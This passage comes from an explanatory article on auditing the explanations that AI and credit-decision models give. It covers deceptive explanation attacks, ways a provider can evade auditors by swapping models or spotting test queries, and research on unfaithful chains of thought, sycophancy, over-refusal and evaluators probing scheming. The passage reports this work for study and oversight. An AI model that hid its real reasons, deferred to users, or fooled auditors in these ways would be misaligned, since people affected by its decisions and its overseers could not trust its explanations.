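The attack can produce explanations that contradict each other across cases, because the provider may need a different C′ for each case. In a later version of the paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) imagine a club that turns away disguised guests aged 60 or older. The provider deletes the age test before explaining each decision. A disguised guest of 62 hears that the club does not let in disguised people, and a disguised guest of 49 hears that it does. These explanations form a contradictory pair, but each guest hears only one.

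The two guests are also what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, meaning two cases with identical legitimate facts and different answers. Such a pair proves that the classifier is discriminatory, because a legitimate one would by definition treat both cases alike. Every discriminatory classifier has at least one incoherent pair, because if changing the hidden facts never changed an answer, the classifier would be legitimate. An auditor who tested every possible file would therefore find a pair, but even a file with a few dozen fields has far too many possible versions to test.

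If the bank denies using postcodes, Ana's file and the copy with a southern postcode are an incoherent pair. Ana's and Ben's files are not an incoherent pair because their debts differ, and a strange but legitimate classifier could decline applicants with debts at 40% of income and approve those at 44%. Ben's approval rules out the stated 35% limit, but it does not show what the bank uses instead.

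The auditor can find incoherent pairs from the answers alone. But the explanations commit the bank to a list of admitted reasons, and the auditor needs that list to decide which facts to hold fixed and which to vary.

The proof also assumes that the auditor knows and controls everything the classifier uses. If the bank looks up each applicant's record at a credit agency, two files that look alike to the auditor may differ in the bank's system. Researchers counted up to 893 features in Facebook's system for placing advertisements, as Le Merrer and Trédan mention. Le Merrer and Trédan also exclude proxies, which are permitted facts that stand in for forbidden ones, from their analysis. If the bank's model penalised short employment, and members of a minority changed jobs more often, the auditor could not detect the resulting disadvantage by comparing copies of a file that differed only in postcode.

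### How many pairs to test

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how easily an auditor could find an incoherent pair. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad risk, and treated four of the features as hidden. They then took 50 customers, gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often a network's answer changed.

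The rate of change determines how many pairs an auditor needs. If a random pair exposes the classifier with probability p, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p, and n independent pairs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence of finding at least one incoherent pair, the auditor sets this to 0.01:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p)

| Features changed | Answers that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
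|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper gives 160 and 2,555 as the numbers for 99% confidence, but they match 99.9%. It also swaps the counts for age and employment. The corrected numbers reduce the auditor's task by about a third. A hundred or so pairs is a modest number for software to send, but a lot for a person who has received one letter.

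The rates varied widely between networks. With all four features changed, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points. A network one standard deviation below the average would change 1.12% of its answers, and the auditor would need 409 pairs instead of 107. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, so an auditor should spread them over many applicants instead of making hundreds of copies of Ana's file.

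An auditor who finds no incoherent pairs has only an upper limit on their rate. After 1,000 clean pairs, the auditor can be 99% confident that the postcode changes fewer than 0.46% of answers. At a bank that handles 50,000 applications a year, the postcode could still change the answer for up to about 230 people.

Strong discrimination is easier to find, and Le Merrer and Trédan connect the two with a formula. Suppose the bank approves a share s of files with a southern postcode, and approves the same files αs of the time with a northern one. If moving a file south never turns an approval into a refusal, the chance that a pair is incoherent is:

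p = s(1 − α)

If the bank approves 50% of the southern copies and 40% of the northern ones, α is 0.8 and p is 10%, so 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. If it approves only 5% and 4%, α is the same but p is 1%, and the auditor needs 459 pairs. When a bank refuses nearly everyone, most pairs consist of two refusals and give the auditor no information.

The provider can also hinder the auditor by limiting how many requests one user may send, or by blocking a user who sends suspicious ones. When Le Merrer and Trédan filled in a hidden feature at random instead of copying it from a real customer, 8.09% of the answers changed, which would cut the number of pairs needed to 55. But they warn that a provider may recognise such artificial profiles as tests.

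### Models whose answers vary

These proofs assume that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, which a language model may not do. Suppose the bank's model ignores postcodes but approves files like Ana's in 30% of runs. Two identical copies would then get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so one mismatch between a northern and a southern copy would not prove that the model uses postcodes.

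The auditor can run each copy many times and compare the refusal rates. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the model refuses Ana's northern copy 90% of the time and her southern copy 60% of the time, a standard calculation gives about 29 runs of each copy. If the rates are 70% and 60%, the auditor needs about 353 runs of each.

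An auditor can usually use fewer queries by running many different pairs once each and comparing the directions of the mismatches. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the model approves only the southern copy 60 times and only the northern copy 30 times. If the mismatches were due to chance alone, both directions should be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 audits. But this test can miss a model that uses postcodes to help some northern applicants and harm others, because the effects may cancel out.

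### How many cases an explanation covers

An auditor may also want to know whether the explanations are accurate, even without suspecting any particular hidden fact. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data this takes. In the paper, an explanation of a case x consists of a region Rₓ of similar cases and a simple rule gₓ that is supposed to match the classifier within that region. If the bank tells Ana that it declines applicants whose debt payments exceed 35% of income, the region is everyone above 35% and the rule is "decline".

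The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the rule is wrong. If the bank approves 12% of applicants above the limit, the local loss of Ana's explanation is 0.12. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.10, and tries to estimate the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

The difficulty depends on the size of the regions. The local mass of an explanation is the probability that a randomly chosen case falls in its region, and λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation the provider gives. Among n random cases, an average of nλ fall in the smallest region. To get k cases there, the auditor needs about:

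n = k / λ

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there is some classifier and some set of explanations for which the method needs roughly 1/λ cases. With fewer, it is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method for which the number of cases needed grows no faster than 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound concerns the worst case, so a particular bank's explanations could be easier to check.

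The number of queries needed grows quickly as an explanation includes more conditions. Suppose each condition fits 30% of applicants, independently of the others, and the auditor wants to see 20 cases that meet all the conditions.

| Conditions in the explanation | Applicants covered (λ) | Random files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (debts above 35% of income) | 30% | 67 |
| 2 (and less than a year in the job) | 9% | 222 |
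| 4 | 0.81% | about 2,500 |
| 8 | 0.0066% | about 305,000 |

To check one explanation with eight conditions against 20 cases, the auditor would need every application the bank receives in six years. A more detailed explanation is harder to check, though it may look more informative to Ana. In the extreme case, the region contains only Ana, as with the rule in the bouncer problem that refuses one person and accepts everybody else.

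A provider's explanations may apply only to narrow regions even if the provider doesn't intend to mislead anyone. In one example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier outputs yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one. Each explanation fits a straight boundary to the classifier in a ball around a point. For a point on the outer sphere, a large ball contains too much of the curve, and the straight boundary gets at least a sixth of the cases wrong. A ball small enough to avoid this covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which is 1 in 27 for four dimensions, 1 in 19,683 for ten, and about 1 in 94 billion for 24.

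Real credit data do not lie on nested spheres, and the paper does not measure λ for explanation methods in use. It argues from published examples that λ must be extremely small for images. For tables with few columns, it accepts that one method, Anchors, can give explanations that auditors can check. Anchors looks for the largest possible region in which the answer stays mostly the same.

The theorem also assumes that the auditor receives random cases, as a consumer group does when it collects its members' letters. An auditor who can submit invented files can place them inside the region, for example by writing 20 files that meet all eight conditions. The number of queries needed then no longer depends on λ. The files still have to resemble those of real applicants, because the local loss is a share of actual applicants.

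Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is honest, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the region covers only applicants from Ana's neighbourhood with debts above 35% of income, and the bank declines everyone from that neighbourhood. The rule "decline" would then match every decision in the region, even though the bank did not base those decisions on debt.

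### What truthful explanations save

Explanations can replace a large number of tests if the auditor can trust them. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) ask how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a classifier is sensitive to one feature, such as a postcode. Their baseline is the method already described, in which the auditor tests random pairs that differ only in that feature. They then assume that the provider answers truthfully and see how many queries different kinds of explanation save.

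The largest saving is for linear classifiers, which add up the features with fixed weights and approve anyone whose total is high enough. The explanation here is a counterfactual, the closest file that would get the other answer. One is enough. The boundary between approval and refusal is flat, and the shortest way to a flat boundary runs at a right angle to it. The weights w point in that direction, so the difference between Ana's file x and the closest approved file x′ is a multiple of the weights:

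x − x′ = t · w

Suppose the bank represents each postcode by a number. The classifier uses this number if it differs between the two files. Otherwise, its weight is zero.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a file, and the explanation is the list of tests that led to the answer. The auditor looks for the suspected feature in that list. If it is missing, the auditor changes another value so that the file takes a different path through the tree, then queries the model again. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but Yadav and colleagues usually needed far fewer queries. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

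| Dataset and suspected feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest type, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Explanations no longer reduce the number of queries needed if the provider lies. The public relations attack on a decision tree deletes the questions this auditor is looking for, so the auditor could explore the whole tree and wrongly conclude that sex played no part.

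Yadav and colleagues consider whether the auditor could verify the explanations first. For Anchors, this means sampling cases from the region an explanation covers and checking how many get the stated answer. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, their formula requires up to 738 cases for a single explanation. With the same confidence, 59 random pairs are enough to detect a feature that changes 5% of answers. They conclude that when the provider is likely to lie, the auditor should ignore the explanations and test pairs.

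An auditor can check with one query whether a counterfactual holds, such as whether the model approves an application when monthly debt payments drop from €1,000 to €800. Showing that no smaller change would have worked takes many more queries, because the auditor has to try payments between €800 and €1,000 and combinations of changes to other fields.

None of this helps if the bank answers the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses on applicants. Yadav and colleagues say that an auditor cannot detect a complete substitution from queries alone, but an auditor who already has some genuine decisions can catch false answers. The bank's auditor could collect decision letters from real applicants, resubmit their files and check whether the answers match the letters.

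### From classifiers to free text

All these theorems concern classifiers with fixed inputs and explanations that state a precise rule. A language model's explanation is prose, and only some of the results apply to it.

The result about single explanations also applies fully to explanations in prose. A provider has more freedom in prose than in a formal rule, so if one formal explanation cannot expose a hidden ground for a decision, one letter cannot either. The bank does not have to plan the deception, because a model's post-hoc explanation can work in the same way as the public relations attack.

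Testing with pairs also works for language models, as long as the auditor allows for randomness, because it relies on answers rather than explanations. The percentages from the German Credit experiment do not apply to language models because they describe small neural networks trained on 1,000 customers, so an auditor would need a pilot test to estimate p.

The relation between λ and the amount of data applies only when an explanation has a definite region, as "We decline applicants whose debts exceed 35% of income" does. "Her debts are too high" is indefinite because it doesn't specify what counts as high or for whom. If the auditor finds an approved applicant with larger debts, the bank can reply that Ana's were too high for someone with only eight months in a job. If the next such applicant also has eight months in a job, the bank can add another condition. Each reply shrinks the region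 and makes the explanation harder to test. The auditor can prevent this by having the bank state the limit and any exceptions before testing starts.

The result that one counterfactual is enough does not carry over to language models. It requires a flat decision boundary and a provider that can find the closest point on it, and experiments have shown that language models are poor at naming the smallest change that would reverse their own answers.

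### More access than queries

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only workable option is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. The other two papers suggest cryptography, which might let a provider prove that an answer and its explanation came from a particular model without revealing the model. Yadav and colleagues also propose that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

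The bank's auditor could solve the most serious problems with much less than full access. If the auditor could run the bank's model and instructions on a separate machine, the bank could not limit the number of queries or notice which files were tests, and testing 1,704 pairs would be routine. Records linking that version of the model to the letters already sent would show that the bank had not substituted a different model.

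By late 2026, some outside evaluators had much more than query access to the largest AI developers' models. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argued for going further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), because testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally, and because risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

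Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

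OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". One of their questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors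 but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

These evaluators study dangerous behaviour in the developers' own models and have no mandate to examine how a bank uses one to decide on loans. The bank's auditor would have to negotiate access separately or rely on a regulator's powers.

When an auditor gets more access, the public still has a version of the original problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Unlike Ana, readers know that something is missing, but they still cannot check the conclusions against the evidence and have to trust METR's judgement.

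## Making models explain themselves more consistently

Turpin observed in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that developers in 2023 trained language models by scoring one output at a time. Two letters can then both score well even if one refuses Ana's application because eight months in a job is unstable and the other approves Ben's because eight months is stable. Turpin proposed scoring outputs together and penalising a model for contradictions between them.

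Turpin hoped that this would make a model's reasoning depend less on context. If the bank's model changes its standard of stable employment to suit each applicant, it risks a penalty whenever the training procedure compares two of its letters. Since any two letters might be compared, the safest strategy is to apply one standard to everyone. An applicant's postcode would then have less influence on the argument. But the model could also avoid penalties by citing Ana's "overall profile", which would not contradict any other letter, and Turpin did not say how to prevent that.

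Turpin did foresee two other difficulties. People can't easily judge whether two statements conflict when they don't know the subject. It may also be hard to find inputs that expose contradictions without a theory of why the model changes its answer. For example, a developer who doesn't suspect that postcodes affect the model's answer has no reason to compare Ana's file with a copy that has a southern postcode.

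*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes the most common method so far. The model generates candidate outputs, a filter keeps those that are consistent with each other, and developers fine-tune the model on them. Developers could also repeat the cycle with the improved model. When two outputs disagree, they have to choose which one to change. If the bank's model states a 35% debt limit but approves Ben at 44%, training can correct the stated limit or reverse the approval, but only reversing the approval changes Ben's outcome.

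### Supplying background facts

Most of the contradictions that Jang and colleagues found with their search, eKnowIA, included a claim that conflicts with common sense, such as that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. They therefore tried adding relevant facts to the model's input. For each thing named in the fixed part of the input, a program collected facts from the ConceptNet database and kept the one with the highest score. Facts scored higher if they had a high weight in ConceptNet and if their kind of relation was rare among the facts collected.

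When given the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, WT5-base accepted both statements about the man in the desert and explained them in the same way. The program also supplied the fact that air has oxygen, which did no harm.

| Model and task | Items with a contradiction, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NILE, pairs of sentences | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base, pairs of sentences | 12.88% | 11.45% |
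| CAGE, common-sense questions | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5-base, common-sense questions | 0.95% | 0.84% |

Jang and colleagues report that the facts prevented contradictions on 58% of the items where the search had found them. About 20% of the items with contradictions afterward had none before. If both figures had held for WT5-base on pairs of sentences, its contradiction rate would have fallen to about 6.8%. Its actual rate was higher, so the facts must have prevented fewer contradictions than average for that model, or more new ones must have appeared.

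The models' accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and people rated the explanations about as highly as before. The researchers found almost no overlap between the ConceptNet facts used in the search and those used in the remedy, which makes it less likely that the remedy worked only by blocking the search's own substitutions.

The bank could do something similar by adding its lending policy to every request, including a rule that a job counts as stable after six months. The model should then be less likely to call eight months in a job unstable in one letter and stable in another. The policy would not stop a postcode from influencing the decision without appearing in the explanation.

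### Training on follow-up questions

Chen and colleagues developed a method close to Turpin's proposal, called explanation-consistency finetuning. Given a question and an explanation, GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions whose answers the explanation implied. Claude 2 then answered them in line with the explanation. The researchers used different models for these two steps because a model tends to favour its own writing. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B on the resulting examples.

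Training of this kind can teach a model to keep applying a false generalisation, as their sparrow example shows. A model that has explained an answer by saying that all birds can fly must, to be consistent, answer that penguins can fly too.

On the four datasets used for training, the average share of follow-up answers that fitted the explanation rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven unseen datasets it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, a reported relative gain of 4.5%. Average accuracy also rose by two to three percentage points, but accuracy fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on three of the seven unseen datasets.

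Some of the benefit probably came from the stronger models that helped write the training data. On one dataset, when LLaMA-2 generated all the data itself, consistency improved by only 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%. Consistency improved by about 10% when GPT-4 and Claude 2 helped. In the main experiment, the gain was about 6% where the model's original answer was right but only about 1% where it was wrong, and explanations of wrong answers are the ones an auditor would most want to correct.

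A model can become more consistent in this sense by changing its explanation or its later answers, and Chen and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the model was asked whether the television series *The Flash* would get a fourth season. Before training, it explained that programmes are typically cancelled after three seasons, and none of its answers to follow-up questions fitted that claim. After training, it cited the renewal of *The Flash* for a seventh season. This claim was narrower, and 74% of the model's follow-up answers fitted it.

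The other example concerns whether one Marvel film came out after another. The model's explanation hardly changed, and gave the same two release dates before and after training. But the share of answers to follow-up questions that were consistent with the explanation rose from 6% to 95%, because the model now answered those questions differently.

The first kind of change would affect only Ana's letter, while the second could affect other people's loans. A single consistency score doesn't show which change happened, so the bank would have to compare the model's decisions before and after training.

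### Rewarding explanations that fit the answer

Developers can leave the answer alone and train a model to prefer some explanations of it over others. A common technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs. If e⁺ is the preferred explanation of answer a to question q, and e⁻ the rejected one, the loss for that pair is:

loss = −log σ( β [ log M′(e⁺ | q, a) / M(e⁺ | q, a) − log M′(e⁻ | q, a) / M(e⁻ | q, a) ] )

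M is the original model, and M′ is the version being trained. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far M′ may move from M. The loss falls when training makes the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one.

Zhao and Daumé chose the pairs with their PEX score, which measures whether an explanation raises the model's confidence in its own answer. From the 80 explanations sampled for each review, they paired some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest. The average score rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The percentage improvements ranged from 43.1% to 292.3%, but they are hard to interpret because some of the averages started below zero. Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed negative because its best sampled explanations also averaged below zero.

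The researchers also tested whether the new explanations helped a student model predict the first model's answers. They gave the student 10 or 20 reviews with the first model's answers and explanations. The student then predicted the first model's answers to new reviews without explanations. The table gives the student's F1 score out of 100.

| Explaining model and reviews | Student saw answers only | With original explanations | With PEX-trained explanations |
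|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2, hotels | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2, products | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Training on PEX improved the student's predictions every time, by 1.5 to 9.7 points, but larger PEX gains did not reliably lead to larger improvements. Yi-1.5 had the smallest range of PEX gains, yet its explanations of product reviews helped the student most. The student had the same architecture as the model it imitated, so a person or a different model might learn less from the same explanations.

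Admoni and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make models' explanations depend on the same input words as their answers. For each answer, they ranked five explanations by how closely their word attributions matched the answer's, then trained the model to prefer the best explanation over the worst. On a set of common-sense questions, with attributions measured using LIME, this raised the larger Llama model's average rank correlation between answer and explanation attributions from 0.182 to 0.206. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079. The model's accuracy on the same kind of question changed by less than 1%, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5%.

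The improvement carried over to two datasets that the researchers had not used in training, where the correlation rose by about 10–14%. However, the larger model's accuracy fell by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points in three of four tests on these datasets, a greater loss than on familiar questions.

These gains also depended on the trained model giving both the answers and the explanations. A bank might prefer to keep its tested decision model and have the trained version write only the letters. When the researchers tried this arrangement with the larger model, agreement fell by 3–6% on one of the two unfamiliar datasets and rose on the other.

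The improvement did not carry over to other attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues argue that the training did not merely exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8%. This is weak evidence because the cosine scores came from the same LIME values, and the 92.8% increase was from about 0.011 to 0.021. On a Qwen model, the worst explanations improved only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median got worse.

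They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations, without showing the model the rejected ones. Average agreement fell by about 40%, so the comparison with bad explanations seems to have been essential.

### Making a model ignore a cue

A model that changes its argument to suit a user's opinion can contradict what it would otherwise have said. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning whether or not a user suggested an answer. They collected the model's reasoning on ordinary questions. Then they added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer to each question and fine-tuned the model to reply with its original reasoning.

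Because the target is the model's own earlier output, nobody needs to know the right answer or judge whether two explanations conflict. This avoids Turpin's first difficulty but does not fully avoid the second, since developers must still think of a cue to train on.

The researchers tested the model on eight other cues to find out whether one cue would be enough. Most of the figures below show how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. The figures for "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts show how often the answer changed. The control model received extra training on its own replies to ordinary questions.

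| Cue | Original model | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square marks the answer | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two texts for comparison change places | 51% | 48% | 49% |

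Training reduced the effect of the familiar cue by 86%, even on new kinds of question, and the effect of the eight unfamiliar cues by an average of 37%. It barely helped with arguments for a wrong answer or with the order of texts. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model may copy flawed steps from an argument, and that changing the order adds no sentence that the model could learn to ignore. A postcode is more like the order of texts than like a user's suggestion, because it is an ordinary part of the file.

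Training did not make the model more likely to mention the cues that still affected its answers. The researchers read 1,040 responses from all versions of the model in which the answer was the one a cue favoured. For most cues, no response mentioned the cue. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, 4% of the original model's responses mentioned the suggestion, and none of the trained model's did.

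Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, repeated the method on newer Google models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with a version that works on a model's internal values instead of its text. If h(p) stands for those values when the model reads prompt p, the second version minimises:

average of ‖ h(prompt with cue) − h(prompt without cue) ‖²

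The average covers every layer of the model, but only the words that both prompts end with. Both methods made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, by similar amounts and without lowering their scores on general-knowledge questions. Training on text worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests.

Irpan and colleagues also found that models did worse when trained on replies GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study than when trained on their own fresh replies. But their study measured only answers and refusals, not whether the models' explanations became more faithful.

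### Making a model admit a cue

Developers can also let a cue keep influencing the answer and train the model to report the cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this with chains of thought in four steps.

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and answers it again without the cue.
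2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to state openly that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. The researchers train the first model to write reasoning like the successful versions and unlike the failed ones.

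In one example, a person who had eaten a spouse's last doughnut asked whether this was unacceptable and suggested that it was not. The original model called the act minor and answered no. After training, the model still deferred to the user and answered no, but a reader could now see why. It reasoned that most people would find the act unacceptable, then said it would adjust its response to the user's opinion.

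Hase and Potts scored the reasoning by whether the simulator could identify the answers that depended on a cue without flagging the others. After training, the score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on the four datasets in their main test. On one of them, the simulator identified 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The model's accuracy on the questions usually changed by no more than one or two points.

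Training worked much better than instructions. Describing the whole test to a large Qwen model in the prompt helped, but training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt. More reasoning effort made almost no difference with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Turpin had found that asking models to be unbiased reduced the effect of social stereotypes, but doubted that prompts could deal with biases nobody had thought to name.

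The method hardly worked for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. It raised the score for these cues only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer in the same experiment. The researchers suggest that language models may handle negation badly.

When they trained models on ordinary related questions instead of planted cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain did not come from the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict for a simulator that never saw the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with ordinary questions either. For example, if a bank trained its model to admit the influence of a branch manager's note, the model would probably still not mention the influence of postcodes.

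### Matching stated rules to behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to agree with their own general rules. They asked a model to describe how it handles a category of requests, and separately gave it a request from that category. A scoring function then rated how well the stated rule predicted the response. The researchers could use the rating to improve the rule (explanation training), the response (behaviour training) or both:

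loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

The first experiment used a task in which a stated rule is easy to check. A model learned to produce runs of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then had to state the biases. Explanation training rewarded it for stating a probability that fitted its own runs. On ten coins held out from this training, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model taught the true biases of all the other coins scored 0.62, so rewarding consistency with the model's own runs worked about as well as teaching it the correct answers.

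The second task concerned when Llama-3.1-8B refuses requests. Copies of the model judged whether each response followed the stated rule. The researchers gave these copies conflicting ethical outlooks so that a vague rule would tend to divide them and score lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the rules to predict refusals. The table shows NSG, the share of prediction errors that the rules removed, on 400 borderline requests. The last column comes from a separate test, in which Gemini wrote requests that, according to the rules, Llama would refuse.

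| Training | NSG | Requests refused as the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% |

Behaviour training cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues call this a small shift, but a bank would not consider a tenfold rise in wrongly refused customers small. In the test with Gemini's requests, behaviour training also did slightly worse than similar training in which the judge saw no stated rule.

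Explanation training sometimes made the model's stated rule agree with its behaviour by weakening the rule. In one case, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model offered to help, although its stated rule prohibited promoting discrimination. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only extreme material such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, so the agreement score rose from 0 to 1. After behaviour training, the model refused the request.

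The narrower rule described the model more accurately, and an auditor who noticed that it omitted discrimination would have learned something important. The narrower rule also makes the rise from 36% to 92% less impressive, because a rule to refuse only extreme requests is easier for a model to follow.

Without precautions, the models tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for every situation. Turpin's penalty would also have permitted this vagueness. The researchers countered it by using the jury and requiring each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. The training requests also have to include both cases where a rule calls for refusal and cases where it calls for compliance. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that its stated refusals went largely untested. A bank that trained its model only on approved applications would similarly leave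 the model's stated reasons for rejection untested.

### Teaching a model what changes its answers

AI agents can now take on Turpin's second difficulty, finding the right inputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to test it and measures how often the behaviour recurs. A complete investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1–2.

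In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 replies. The line had parameters called "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model misread the line in only one of 30 replies, so the names had misled it.

The researchers then trained two Qwen models on questions about such edits. After giving a reply, the model had to say whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed its reply. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or fewer. Both models became much better at this, including on prompts from a different source and on planted cues, which the training had not covered.

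The models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did after reading the same conversations, so they had no clear advantage over another capable model. In a further test, two models learned to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and neither was better at predicting itself. This suggests that the training taught them how a model tends to behave without giving them access to its internal states.

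In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe how its output would change if part of the input were removed. Its descriptions were exactly right 63.8% of the time, up from 8.1% without training. When Llama was trained to describe the same changes in Qwen3-8B's output, it was right 58.1% of the time. Llama may have done better on itself because it has access to its own workings, or Qwen may be harder to predict. The researchers also trained models to predict the effect of altering their internal values, which ties explanations more directly to the computation.

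Yes-or-no predictions are of limited use to an auditor, who can usually make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to explain their behaviour freely, which could reveal a cause that nobody had suspected. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a planted cue had decided its answer, but the smaller one did not improve. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

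### Choosing a method for the bank

The last column of the table is a forecast for a model that decides cases like Ana's by postcode but cites debts in its explanations. The forecast is based on how each method works, since nobody has tried these methods on such a model.

| Method | What changes | What it has to agree with | Likely effect on Ana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts | Explanations and answers | Known facts or bank policy | One standard for debts and jobs, but the postcode still decides |
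| Follow-up questions | Explanations and later answers | The first explanation | Debts may start to decide, or the stated reason may change |
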